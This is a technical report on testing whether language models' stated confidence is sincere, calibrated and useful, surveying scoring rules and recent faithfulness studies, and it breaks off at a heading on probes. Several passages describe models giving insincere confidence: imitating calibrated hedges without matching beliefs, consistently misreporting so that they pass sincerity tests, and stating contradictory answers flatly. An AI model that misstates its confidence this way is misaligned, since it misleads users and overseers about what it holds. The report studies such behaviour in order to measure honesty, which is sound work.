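# Testing whether a language model's uncertainty reports are sincere, accurate and useful

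## What it means for a stated probability to be sincere, accurate or useful

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, given the text so far. Chat systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models. They answer fluently whether or not the answer is right, so users often have to decide how far to trust it. A confidence report, which the model adds to its answer, is meant to help them decide. It can be a probability, such as "I am 80% sure", or a hedge, such as "I think so, but I'm not certain". This probability or hedge is the model's stated confidence, which many papers call verbal or verbalized confidence.

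A model's statement that it is "80% sure" of an answer is sincere if it matches the model's own degree of confidence, supposing it has one. It is accurate if about 80% of the answers given with that probability are right, and useful if it helps the reader choose better. A report can have any of these properties without the others, so evidence for one is not evidence for the rest.

Murphy's *What is a good forecast?* (1993) distinguishes three ways a weather forecast can be good. It is consistent if it matches the forecaster's judgment, has quality if it matches the weather, and has value if it benefits the people who use it. These correspond to sincere, accurate and useful in this report. Brooks and Doswell (1996) used the same scheme but acknowledged that they could not assess the consistency of the forecasts they examined, because an outsider can see the forecasts and the weather but not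 the forecaster's judgment.

### Definitions

The stated confidence $s$ is the confidence the model reports in an answer, as a number from 0 to 1. The internal confidence $b$ is whatever state of the model counts as its own degree of belief that the answer is right. The outcome frequency $p$ is the share of answers in a group that are right.

A report is sincere when $s = b$. Papers on language models more often say "faithful". Reports are accurate, or calibrated, when the answers at each level of stated confidence are right that often:

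$$\Pr(\text{right} \mid s) = s$$

Of the answers given 80%, then, 80% are right. Reports are useful when the recipient's gain is above zero:

$$G = V_{\text{with report}} - V_{\text{without report}}$$

Here $V$ is the value of the recipient's decisions. A single report can be sincere, but only a set of reports can be calibrated, because one answer is either right or wrong. Reports are useful only to a recipient with something at stake, and the same reports can help one person and harm another.

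Nobody observes $b$ directly, so researchers use a stand-in: how often the model repeats an answer when asked again, what a small classifier (a "probe") predicts from the network's internal activity, which bets the model takes, or the probability its output layer gives to the words of the answer.

That last quantity, token probability, comes straight from how the network works. The final layer gives each token $k$ (a word or word fragment) a score $x_k$, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

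$$\Pr(k) = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

The user chooses the temperature $T$. If there are only two candidate tokens, with scores 2 and 0, the leading one has a probability of 0.88 at $T = 1$, 0.98 at $T = 0.5$ and 0.73 at $T = 2$. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, find it hard to see how a model's own confidence could depend on a setting that somebody else chose. They suggest the value used in training, typically 1, as the least arbitrary.

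The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of its token probabilities. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, point out that token probabilities measure uncertainty over ways of wording a claim. If a claim has many paraphrases, each may get a low probability even when the model is confident of the claim itself. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoid this problem by having the model propose an answer, asking it whether that answer is true, and taking the probability of "True", which they call P(True).

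### When to accept an answer

Suppose the recipient must either accept an answer or check it. Accepting a right answer is worth 1, accepting a wrong one costs $L$, and checking is worth 0. If the answer is right with probability $p$, accepting it is worth $p - (1-p)L$ on average. That is zero or more exactly when

$$p \ge \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The threshold is two thirds when $L = 2$ and one third when $L = 0.5$. The recipient does not know $p$, so a recipient who takes the report at face value uses $s$ instead.

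Two papers use equivalent forms of this rule. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes it as an exam instruction for models, with a penalty for a wrong answer of 1 point at a confidence threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but the rule gives 3.) *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) uses a bet that wins $r$ points if an event occurs and loses one point if it does not. The bet is worth taking when the event's probability is above $1/(r+1)$, which is the same threshold with $r = 1/L$.

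### One hundred questions, four ways of reporting

Suppose a model answers 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. On the easy questions, its internal confidence in each answer is 0.95, and it gets 45 right. On the hard questions, its internal confidence in each answer is 0.75, and it gets 25 right. The model is a little overconfident on the easy questions and badly overconfident on the hard ones. The user cannot tell the two kinds apart, but knows that the model is right 70% of the time overall.

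The table compares four ways the model could report, each written as easy/hard. The user takes every number at face value.

| Report | Mean gap from internal confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | User's total, L = 2 | User's total, L = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95/0.75 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.2025 | 10 | 55 |
| 0.7/0.7 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 10 | 55 |
| 0.9/0.5 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 35 | 55 |
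| 1/0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 35 | 42.5 |

When $L = 2$, a user with no report accepts everything, since 0.7 is above two thirds, and ends with 70 − 2 × 30 = 10. The sincere report, 0.95/0.75, produces no gain, because both numbers are above two thirds and the user still accepts everything. The 0.7/0.7 report is perfectly calibrated, because 70 of the 100 answers are right, but it produces no gain either. With the 0.9/0.5 report, the user accepts the easy answers and checks the hard ones, ending with 45 − 2 × 5 = 35, a gain of 25. The 1/0 report, a bare accept-or-check signal, is neither sincere nor calibrated, but it leads to the same choices and the same 35.

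At $L = 0.5$, a wrong answer loses half as much as a correct one gains, so the best policy is to accept everything, for a total of 70 − 0.5 × 30 = 55. Users can do that with three of the reports. With the 1/0 report, they check 50 answers that were worth accepting, and the total falls to 42.5, which is worse than having no report. Users can apply their own stakes to the 0.9/0.5 report, but a bare signal already has somebody's stakes built into it.

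The usefulness of the sincere report also depends on the stakes. At $L = 4$ the threshold is 0.8. A user with no report would check every answer and score 0. A user who sees 0.95 for easy answers and 0.75 for hard ones would accept only the easy ones and score 45 − 4 × 5 = 25. These overconfident numbers are as useful as the calibrated ones here, although they were no help at $L = 2$.

All this assumes that the user takes the stated probabilities at face value. Someone who has watched the model for a while may have learned that it is right only half the time when it says "0.75", and can then translate 0.95/0.75 into 0.9/0.5 before deciding. The same goes for 1/0. Experience can't help the user correct 0.7/0.7, because the model gives the same number for easy and hard questions.

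Suppose instead that the model gives the same answers but has an internal confidence of 0.7 in each one and reports 0.7. Its reports are sincere and calibrated, but they don't help anyone at any value of $L$.

### What the standard scores measure

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into $K$ groups, usually by stated confidence, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_k - \text{conf}_k\bigr|$$

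Here $n_k$ of the $N$ answers fall in group $k$, $\text{acc}_k$ is the share of them that are right, and $\text{conf}_k$ is their mean stated confidence. The model that says 0.95 on the easy questions and 0.75 on the hard ones has gaps of 0.05 and 0.25, so its ECE is 0.15. Kadavath and colleagues use ten groups of equal size. ECE depends on the grouping. A model that said 0.5 on the easy questions and 0.9 on the hard ones would have an ECE of 0.4 with two groups. With one group its ECE would be 0, because its underconfidence on the easy questions would cancel its overconfidence on the hard ones.

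The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, that is, how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s_{\text{right}} > s_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_{\text{right}} = s_{\text{wrong}})$$

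The example has 70 × 30 = 2,100 such pairs. Any set of reports that gives the easy questions a higher probability than the hard ones ranks 1,125 pairs correctly and ties 850, which gives a score of 0.74 when each tie counts as half. Only the order of the probabilities affects the score, so 0.95/0.75, 0.9/0.5 and 1/0 all score the same. Reporting 0.7/0.7 ties every pair and scores 0.5, which is chance.

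The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated confidence and outcome, where $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (s_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better, and always saying 0.5 scores 0.25. Lin and colleagues and Kadavath and colleagues both note that this score mixes calibration with the ability to tell answers apart. In the example, the two can be separated. For a group with stated confidence $s$ and outcome frequency $p$, the mean penalty is $(s-p)^2 + p(1-p)$, where the first term measures miscalibration and the second measures the uncertainty left within the group. The 0.9/0.5 report scores 0.17, all of it from the second term. The sincere report has the same 0.17 penalty, plus 0.0325 for miscalibration. The 0.7/0.7 report is calibrated but gives both groups the same probability, and it scores 0.21.

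The same expression shows why statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule. If the true chance is $p$ and the report is $q$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

This is lowest only when $q = p$. Many natural-looking scores lack this property. For example, suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between report and outcome. With $p = 0.7$, the average penalty would be 0.42 for an honest report of 0.7 but only 0.30 for a report of 1, so the score would reward exaggeration. ECE is not proper either, since it gives 0.7/0.7 and 0.9/0.5 the same perfect score.

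"The true chance" could mean the forecaster's belief, $b$, or the event's actual probability, $p$, and the difference matters for sincerity. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe how experimenters use proper rules to elicit people's beliefs. The experimenters pay $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if the event happens and $1-x^2$ if it does not, where $x$ is the stated probability. A person who wants money calculates the expected payment from their own belief, so they expect to earn the most by reporting $b$. In the example, a forecaster with internal confidences of 0.95 and 0.75 would expect a Brier score of about 0.12 from reporting those numbers and 0.15 from reporting 0.9 and 0.5. Lower scores are better, but the actual scores are 0.2025 for the first report and 0.17 for the second. Herrmann and Levinstein add that a language model cannot receive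 the payment and may not care about money, so offering it a score does not elicit belief in this way. Training that rewards the score on actual outcomes, however, pushes reports toward $p$.

None of these scores measures usefulness. The 1/0 report has the worst ECE and Brier score in the table, yet it ties for the highest total at $L = 2$. Murphy had already noted, from studies of weather forecasts, that the relation between quality and value is nonlinear and that value may sometimes fall as quality rises.

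### When a calibrated hedge misstates what the model holds

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) describes a thought experiment in which an accurate report of uncertainty is insincere. A model trained on factually wrong text, such as the output of conspiracy channels, becomes very confident of a false claim A. To be calibrated, it may have to say something like "I think A, but I'm really not sure". That hedge would misrepresent the model's high internal confidence.

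They give another reason to prefer sincerity as a target. Calibration requires a model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and hedges matter most on the questions where models do this badly. A model that cannot tell them apart can be calibrated only if it hedges every answer equally, which is the 0.7/0.7 report. They say that internal confidence, by contrast, is in principle always available to the model. Yona and colleagues build a faithfulness score on this idea.

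The thought experiment proves that the two targets can conflict. The sincere report plainly leaves the person asking about A no better off, since they get a falsehood stated with full confidence. Sincerity is more useful to someone inspecting the model. Lin and colleagues define a model as honest if it can communicate in natural language everything it represents internally and will not misrepresent any internal state. They want this because an honest model could reveal that its internal state is misinformed or malign, and people could then act. In the conspiracy case, a confident "A" exposes the bad training data, which a calibrated hedge would help to hide.

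Lin and colleagues also warn that calibration is compatible with "a certain kind of dishonesty", since a model could imitate a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs. The 0.9/0.5 report in the example is dishonest in this way, because it is accurate and useful but doesn't match what the model believes. They thought GPT-3, the OpenAI model they trained, was unlikely to be doing this, because it stayed calibrated across varied arithmetic questions on which its abilities differ from any human's. That is a reasonable argument that GPT-3 wasn't copying human hedges, but training could still have produced numbers that track accuracy without depending on anything one would call the model's confidence.

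The word "honest" in a paper doesn't reliably indicate which property was tested. Kadavath and colleagues use it to cover truthfulness, calibration, self-knowledge, explainability and the absence of deception. The word "calibrated" can also mislead. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) imagines a model that is 70% confident on each of 50 trivia questions, gets 35 right, and words every answer as "The answer is X". The model's internal confidence is calibrated, but the user sees only its stated confidence, which is close to 100%.

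### Whether a language model has a degree of belief to report

A report can be sincere only if the model has a degree of belief $b$ for it to match. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence, and they disagree about whether language models have any. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to a model generally mean it literally, as a claim about a state inside the system rather than shorthand for token probabilities. They find it plausible that such states exist, but consider the evidence inconclusive. Probes can predict better than chance from a network's internal activity whether a sentence is true, but a state that carries information about truth need not be a belief or come in degrees.

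Sceptics often argue that a language model has no beliefs because it only predicts text. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the goal of training with how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helps them reproduce. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, find this kind of answer insufficient. For them, a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. In a model trained only to predict text, a state is defective if it predicts text badly, and even a true internal picture of the world is only a means of predicting text. On their view, a purely pre-trained model therefore has no beliefs, but one further trained to be truthful may have them, since truth is then part of what its states are for.

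The two papers disagree about whether a state counts as a belief because of what it does or because of what it is supposed to do. They disagree less than they seem to about the chat models people use, since those models have gone through the further training. Hofweber and colleagues concede a weakness here, which is that human raters reward what they believe is true rather than what is true.

Granting credences, how would one find their size? Hofweber and colleagues ask the model "Is it the case that p?" (where "p" is now a proposition) and compare the total probability of all ways of assenting, $as$, with that of all ways of dissenting, $ds$:

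$$cr = \frac{as}{as + ds}$$

If assent gets a probability of 0.60, dissent 0.20 and everything else 0.20, the formula gives a credence of 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. Keeling and Street reject this formula because "probably" and "unlikely" also express attitudes to the claim, and they see no principled way to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". The numbers also shift when the same question is worded differently. Hofweber and colleagues leave hedges out on purpose, because whether a model's hedges match its credence is a separate question that the definition should not settle in advance. That seems the right choice for testing sincerity, but it doesn't stop the numbers from shifting with the wording.

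Their definition captures only revealed belief, meaning what the model would say if asked, and they state that it fails for models that have learned to lie. If $b$ comes from the model's own answers, a model that misreports consistently will pass the sincerity test.

Keeling and Street raise doubts about the other stand-ins too. A single stated number is randomly sampled, so it could have been different. Asking the question many times averages out this randomness, but the spread of answers depends on the temperature and sampling method. Even with neutral settings, they see no explanation for why the spread should reflect a credence.

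Researchers can also test whether a model behaves as if it had a credence, or degree of belief. Keeling and Street observe that if researchers meant "credence" in the economists' sense, as something inferred from choices, the relevant evidence would be consistent choices. Smolin and Wilder have since looked for such evidence. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked 16 questions that called for a probability, a decision or a bet. They then tested whether a single hidden number per case, inferred from some of the answers, could predict the others. For the most capable models, this number ranked the held-out answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse, and their decision thresholds shifted with the framing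 of the problem.

This is the best evidence so far that capable models have something for a confidence report to match. It does not settle whether models literally have beliefs, and Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that they do. They also found that about half the variation in a model's stated probabilities for the same case depended on which passage of reasoning it had just written. So $b$ seems to depend partly on the particular text the model is writing, and not just on the model. A test that estimates $b$ from fresh runs of the question may measure something slightly different from what lay behind the report.

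However, Freedman and Toni (2025), cited in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), found that models cannot report credences that satisfy basic axioms of probability. Humans fail that standard too, so it can hardly be a condition for having credences. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, the better a model's internal state meets four standards, the more sense it makes to call that state a belief. The standards are accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use, meaning that the model draws on the state when it produces its output.

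In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) take the most sceptical position. They argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. On this view, a model that outputs "I am 80% sure" does not state anything, sincerely or insincerely.

Even if the sceptics are right, the definitions of accuracy and usefulness still apply, because neither includes $b$. Answers given with a stated confidence of "80%" can still be right 80% of the time, and a user can still make good decisions using that figure. DeVilling takes roughly this position, denying that models have beliefs while judging their outputs by how they function as claims. Sincerity then means only that the stated confidence agrees with a named stand-in for $b$. This is still worth testing, because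 a user has reason to want to know if a model says "95%" but gives a different answer on every second run.

If a language model has no degree of belief, there is no reason to expect the measurements that stand in for one to agree. Suppose repeated sampling puts a model's confidence at 0.6 and a probe puts it at 0.9. If the model has a degree of belief, at least one of those measurements is wrong. If it has none, they measure two different things, and a report of 0.9 is sincere relative to the probe and insincere relative to the sampling, with no further fact to settle whether the report is sincere.

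## Comparing what a model says with how consistently it answers

Two of the stand-ins for a model's internal confidence require no access to the network's internals. One is token probability, which some companies release along with the model's text. The other is sampling consistency, the share of repeated answers that agree with the original, which anyone can measure by asking the question several more times.

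### Choosing a stand-in

Token probability can be measured in a single run, but using it assumes that the model's probability for the words of an answer is also its confidence in the claim. This can fail when the same claim can be paraphrased in many ways, as Lin and colleagues point out. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. On an opinion question, a small model's token probabilities were spread over many phrasings, although its sampled answers all took the same side. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving the model a fixed list of options and comparing only the probabilities of the option labels.

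That doesn't help with models that reason before they answer, as most leading models now do. The token probability of the final answer then depends on the reasoning that the model has just written. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to option B in 60% of runs and to option C in the other 40%, and the model then gives the option it has reached with probability 0.99. In a run that reaches B, the token probability of B is 0.99. Across all runs, with $x$ for the question and $r$ for a passage of reasoning, it is

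$$\Pr(B \mid x) = \sum_r \Pr(r \mid x)\,\Pr(B \mid x, r) = 0.6 \times 0.99 + 0.4 \times 0.01 \approx 0.60$$

The 0.99 mostly measures how reliably the model copies a conclusion it has already written. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Fu, Conde and colleagues whose title includes the claim that reasoning makes models "more self-confident even when they are wrong". Higher confidence after reasoning can be justified, because a model that has worked through a sum correctly should be surer of the result. Rerunning the question, including the reasoning, can distinguish that case from the 60/40 one, but a single token probability can't.

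Sampling consistency also works when the answers are worded differently, as long as they are compared by meaning. It assumes that a model that is uncertain between two answers will sometimes give one and sometimes the other. This fails when a model makes the same guess every time. In another example from Liang and colleagues, a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer to a maths question, while its internal state lies close to a direction associated with uncertainty. The model has only half a billion parameters, and they call the example's values illustrative, so the example shows that this can happen but not how often. The sampling settings also matter, because a model that always picks its most likely next token will give the same answer to a question every time.

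The tester must also decide what counts as agreement. If a model answers "Honolulu, Hawaii" in some runs and "Hawaii" in others, a rule that requires each answer to imply the other treats these as different. Yona and colleagues count only contradictions as disagreement, so under their rule the two answers agree. They prefer this rule because models often add detail that nobody asked for.

### Scoring one hedged answer

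Yona and colleagues' faithfulness score compares the wording of an answer with its sampling consistency. One of their examples is the sentence "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure", about Barack Obama. The score takes four steps, shown here with invented ratings and counts:

1. A second language model, called the judge, extracts the bare assertion, which is that Obama was born in 1961.
2. The judge rates the decisiveness of the wording from 0 to 1. Decisiveness means the probability that a reader would give the assertion from the wording alone. Suppose the rating is 0.5.
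3. The first model answers the question 20 more times, and the judge checks each answer for a contradiction. If 4 of the 20 give another year, the confidence is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8.
4. The score is one minus the gap, or 1 − |0.5 − 0.8| = 0.7.

For an answer with $n$ assertions, where $d_i$ is the decisiveness of assertion $i$ and $c_i$ is the model's confidence in it, the score averages the gaps:

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |d_i - c_i|$$

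If the model had answered "1961" without a hedge, with a decisiveness of 1, the answer would have scored 0.8. The hedge made the answer less faithful because it expressed too much doubt for a model that gives the same year in most runs. Adding safe facts can also raise the score. If the hedged answer also said that Obama is an American politician, and both decisiveness and confidence were 1 for that assertion, the average gap would halve and the score would rise from 0.7 to 0.85. Scores for long answers full of safe facts are therefore hard to compare with scores for short ones.

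The score also depends on the judge. Yona and colleagues used Google's Gemini Ultra, and found that its decisiveness ratings generally agreed with a survey of how people read phrases such as "highly likely". But in *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) found that this setup's ratings had a correlation of only 0.21 with human ratings on 300 answers rewritten to include hedges, compared with 0.67 for their own judge and instructions. Gani and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 on short texts with a newer judge.

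### What a score of 0.5 means

Averaging $F$ over many answers gives a misleading result. A model that never hedges has a decisiveness of 1 for every answer, so its average score equals its average confidence. If it answers most questions consistently, it can score 0.9 without expressing any uncertainty. Yona and colleagues therefore sort answers into ten bins by confidence, average the scores within each bin, and then average across the bins. This gives low-confidence answers as much weight as high-confidence ones. They call the result cMFG, for conditional mean faithful generation. A model that never hedges now scores 0.5, the average of all confidence levels from 0 to 1.

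Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline for wording that carries no information about confidence. They say that a model gets this score if it always answers decisively or if it picks its decisiveness at random. The first claim is right, but the second depends on what "at random" means, and other uninformative strategies do better. If every answer has the same decisiveness $d$, the score is

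$$1 - \int_0^1 |d - c|\,dc = \tfrac{1}{2} + d(1-d)$$

| How the model words its answers | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Always fully decisive | 0.50 |
| Decisiveness of 1 or 0, by coin toss | 0.50 |
| Decisiveness picked at random between 0 and 1 | 0.67 |
| Always 0.7, roughly "probably" | 0.71 |
| Always 0.5, roughly "about even" | 0.75 |
| Decisiveness equal to confidence | 1.00 |

In every row but the last, the wording is unrelated to the model's confidence. A model that attached "the odds are about even" to every answer would score 0.75. So a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 shows that a model has started hedging, but not that it hedges the answers it is less confident in. To show that, the tester also needs the correlation between decisiveness and confidence across answers.

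### Results for chat models in 2024 and 2025

In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two sets of factual questions: PopQA, which includes many obscure people and works, and Natural Questions, which consists of real users' queries. With a plain prompt, the models scored 0.52 to 0.57, and none of them hedged, even when their repeated answers contradicted one another. When the prompt asked them to hedge if in doubt, Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on PopQA. GPT-4 reached 0.63 on PopQA when the prompt also included examples. All other scores with these hedging prompts were below 0.60. Even in the best cases, decisiveness correlated only weakly with confidence, as models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and did not hedge others that they kept changing.

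Those models are now several generations old. *MetaFaith* extended the test to 16 models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Tulu families, on ten datasets covering factual questions, science, maths and common sense. Average scores were 0.36 to 0.54 when the prompt didn't ask for hedges, and 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of five simple prompts for each model and dataset. Twelve elaborate prompting strategies, such as step-by-step instructions or a promised reward for faithful wording, added at most about 0.08.

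The paper's own method, also called MetaFaith, uses one language model to write instructions for another. Liu and colleagues used a master prompt to have GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write system instructions based on ideas about metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. The most successful instructions described the model as very good at sensing its own uncertainty and included examples of hedging phrases. The method needs no training, so it works on any model that follows instructions. It raised average scores by up to 0.30 over a plain prompt and up to 0.24 over a simple request to hedge. On PopQA, GPT-4o mini's score rose from 0.57 with the simple request to 0.75 with MetaFaith, and Llama 3.1 70B's rose from 0.53 to between 0.72 and 0.74. Human raters preferred the MetaFaith answers to the simply hedged ones 83% of the time.

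Liu and colleagues also tried removing the talk of metacognition while keeping the hedging advice. GPT-4o mini and Llama each still reached 0.68 to 0.69. Across the four models in this comparison, hedging advice alone produced between about half and three quarters of the gain, although Liu and colleagues conclude that the metacognitive framing is crucial. None of the PopQA scores exceeds the 0.75 that a model would get by giving every answer about even odds. The method clearly makes models hedge more, but the evaluation measured only cMFG and accuracy, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from hedging the answers that warranted it.

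The confidence measurements are also questionable. According to the paper, the 20 comparison answers came from beam search, which looks for the most probable outputs instead of drawing them at random. If a model answers "1961" in 95% of random draws, beam search may still return several other years among its top 20, and each counts as much as "1961". The share of agreeing answers then doesn't estimate how often the model gives that answer.

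Liu and colleagues chose sampling consistency partly because the alternatives agreed poorly with the models' wording. That is a questionable reason, since the test is meant to measure this agreement. In an appendix, they replace consistency with P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being true. On PopQA, with prompts that don't ask for hedges, this lowers four models' scores from 0.50–0.59 to 0.01–0.48. Either the wording is much less faithful than the main results suggest, or P(True) and consistency don't measure the same thing.

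### Reasoning models

A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers, and different runs divide the problem into different steps. Gani and colleagues therefore score each step separately. To measure a step's consistency, they keep the question and the earlier steps, have the model continue from that point ten times, and count how many continuations agree with the original step. They also estimate confidence in two other ways. DeepConf measures how sharply the token probabilities peak, and RCC combines token probabilities with the network's hidden states and carries confidence over from earlier steps.

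They tested seven models on problems in maths, science, law and other subjects. The average scores for the two models in their main comparison depend on the stand-in:

| Model | RCC | DeepConf | Sampling consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.771 | 0.784 | 0.660 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.734 | 0.759 | 0.674 |

DeepSeek-R1-8B is the more faithful model by two of the measures and slightly the less faithful by the third. These scores can't be compared with the earlier ones because Gani and colleagues average only over the range of confidence that a model uses. For example, a model that never hedged and whose confidence ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 would score 0.75 on their version.

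The correlations are more informative. The average rank correlation between a step's decisiveness and its confidence was 0.45 for DeepConf, 0.21 for RCC and 0.16 for sampling consistency. DeepConf's lead may partly reflect that it takes its probabilities from the same words the judge rates for decisiveness, including the hedges. DeepConf's raw measure has no upper limit, so Gani and colleagues divide it by 8 and cap it at 1. Dividing by 10 would change every gap but hardly affect the ranking of the steps.

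Training a model to reason made its wording more hesitant without making it less confident by these measures. Gani and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that other researchers had trained on long passages of reasoning. The trained model questioned and corrected itself more in its writing. On graduate-level science questions, decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while RCC confidence rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89. The faithfulness score dropped from 0.82 to 0.53. It is debatable whether this counts as insincerity, because a phrase like "wait, maybe not" in the middle of a calculation may help the model check its work and, unlike a hedge on the final answer, isn't a report to the user.

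The MetaFaith prompt's benefit to faithfulness did not transfer to these models. Their accuracy improved, but their average faithfulness score stayed about the same, whichever stand-in the researchers used.

### Whether hedges have a private meaning

All these scores rate hedges as a human reader would. But a model might reliably use "perhaps" only when it is 90% confident. A reader would misread the word at first but could learn what level of confidence it indicates, just as a user can learn to adjust for an overconfident "0.75".

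In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) looked for such a code in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They asked the models to use at most one hedge per sentence and measured the model's confidence in each sentence by sampling consistency. They defined a hedge's meaning for a model as the average confidence of the sentences containing it. They counted the absence of a hedge as a separate hedge and excluded any hedge that appeared fewer than ten times.

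Within one dataset, the hedges' meanings were fairly stable. A hedge's average confidence on the training questions differed from the confidence of individual test sentences by 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. Across datasets the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29, so a user who learned what the hedges meant on one kind of question could not rely on those meanings for another. Even the small errors are weak evidence that a model uses hedges consistently to signal its confidence, because any hedge will predict that confidence well if it hardly varies.

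The different hedges also meant nearly the same thing. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of their meanings was only 8 to 29% of the average. Most models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order across datasets, with correlations of 0.68 or more for 11 of the 13, but much of that similarity came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. Without the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it stayed at about 0.78 for Qwen3-1.7B. For most models, then, users can learn something about consistency from whether an answer is hedged, but they can learn little that applies across tasks from the choice between "probably" and "possibly".

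Liu and Cohan also tried a MetaFaith-style metacognitive prompt on four models, and it made the hedges' meanings even more alike. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread fell from 29% to 13% of the average. This fits the suspicion that such prompts raise cMFG largely by softening all of a model's wording, though testing this directly would require comparing the correlation between decisiveness and confidence before and after the prompt.

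### Stated numbers against token probabilities

Asking for a number avoids the problem of interpreting hedges. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. They used eight multiple-choice tasks, so they didn't have to judge whether differently worded answers meant the same thing. They compared each rating with the probability the model gave to its chosen option, and the average correlation between the two across individual questions was 0.135.

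The correlation was higher for averages over whole tasks, at 0.48 across combinations of task, model and prompt. Most of this correlation arose because models trained to follow instructions had both higher stated confidence and higher token probabilities than base models, which have had no such training. Among the instruction-trained models alone, the correlation between averages was about zero. The pooled averages alone make stated confidence appear to follow token probability, but a user deciding whether to trust one answer needs the question-level correlation.

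A low correlation doesn't prove that the ratings are insincere. Many instruction-trained models had token probabilities close to 1 and ratings near the top of the scale for almost every question. If a model gives 0.99 to every option it chooses and always reports 10 out of 10, the gap between the two is tiny, but they vary too little to show a correlation. Zhang and colleagues therefore report the size of the gap separately. They found that ratings with more spread had higher correlations with token probability but also larger gaps, so a model can do better on one measure and worse on the other.

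Their prompt experiments are stronger evidence that the ratings are poor reports of the model's token probabilities. Adding criticism, praise or irrelevant text to the prompt raised the ratings and lowered their correlation with token probability. Telling the model to base its rating on its final-layer probabilities did not significantly help.

### Whether consistency measures belief

Keeling and Street's doubt that the spread of a model's sampled answers reflects a degree of belief applies to most of this evidence. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.6 in answer A and 0.4 in answer B, and it was trained to always give its best guess. It will answer A in all 20 runs, so its measured confidence will be 1. The test would then give a higher faithfulness score to the insincere report "definitely A" (1) than to the sincere report "60% sure" (0.6).

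Yona and colleagues describe their framework as generic and say that other measures of confidence could replace consistency, including ones that use the model's internal representations. Zhang and colleagues treat token probability as a second signal to compare with the ratings, not as the model's true uncertainty. Gani and colleagues found that their three stand-ins for uncertainty disagreed about the same passages of reasoning, so they suggest that models may have no single uncertainty signal for words to express.

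This reply is a better defense of the formula than of the results. When Liu and colleagues replaced the stand-in with another measure, the scores fell sharply, and when Gani and colleagues did so, a different model ranked first. A score of 0.7 measured against consistency is therefore no evidence that the model would score 0.7 against any other measure.

The objection is much weaker against the negative findings. Yona and colleagues' basic complaint is about a model that flatly states one of two contradictory answers it is equally likely to give. This misleads the user about what the model would say if asked again, whether or not the model believes anything. A model also seems unlikely to be firmly convinced of an answer that it contradicts in half its runs at ordinary settings. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because a firm belief and a habitual guess can both produce 20 identical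 answers.

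## Reading confidence from inside the network

The network's internal activity might contain signs of doubt that repeated sampling can't detect because they never affect the answer. Researchers look for these signs by training probes to predict some quantity from that activity.

### Building a probe

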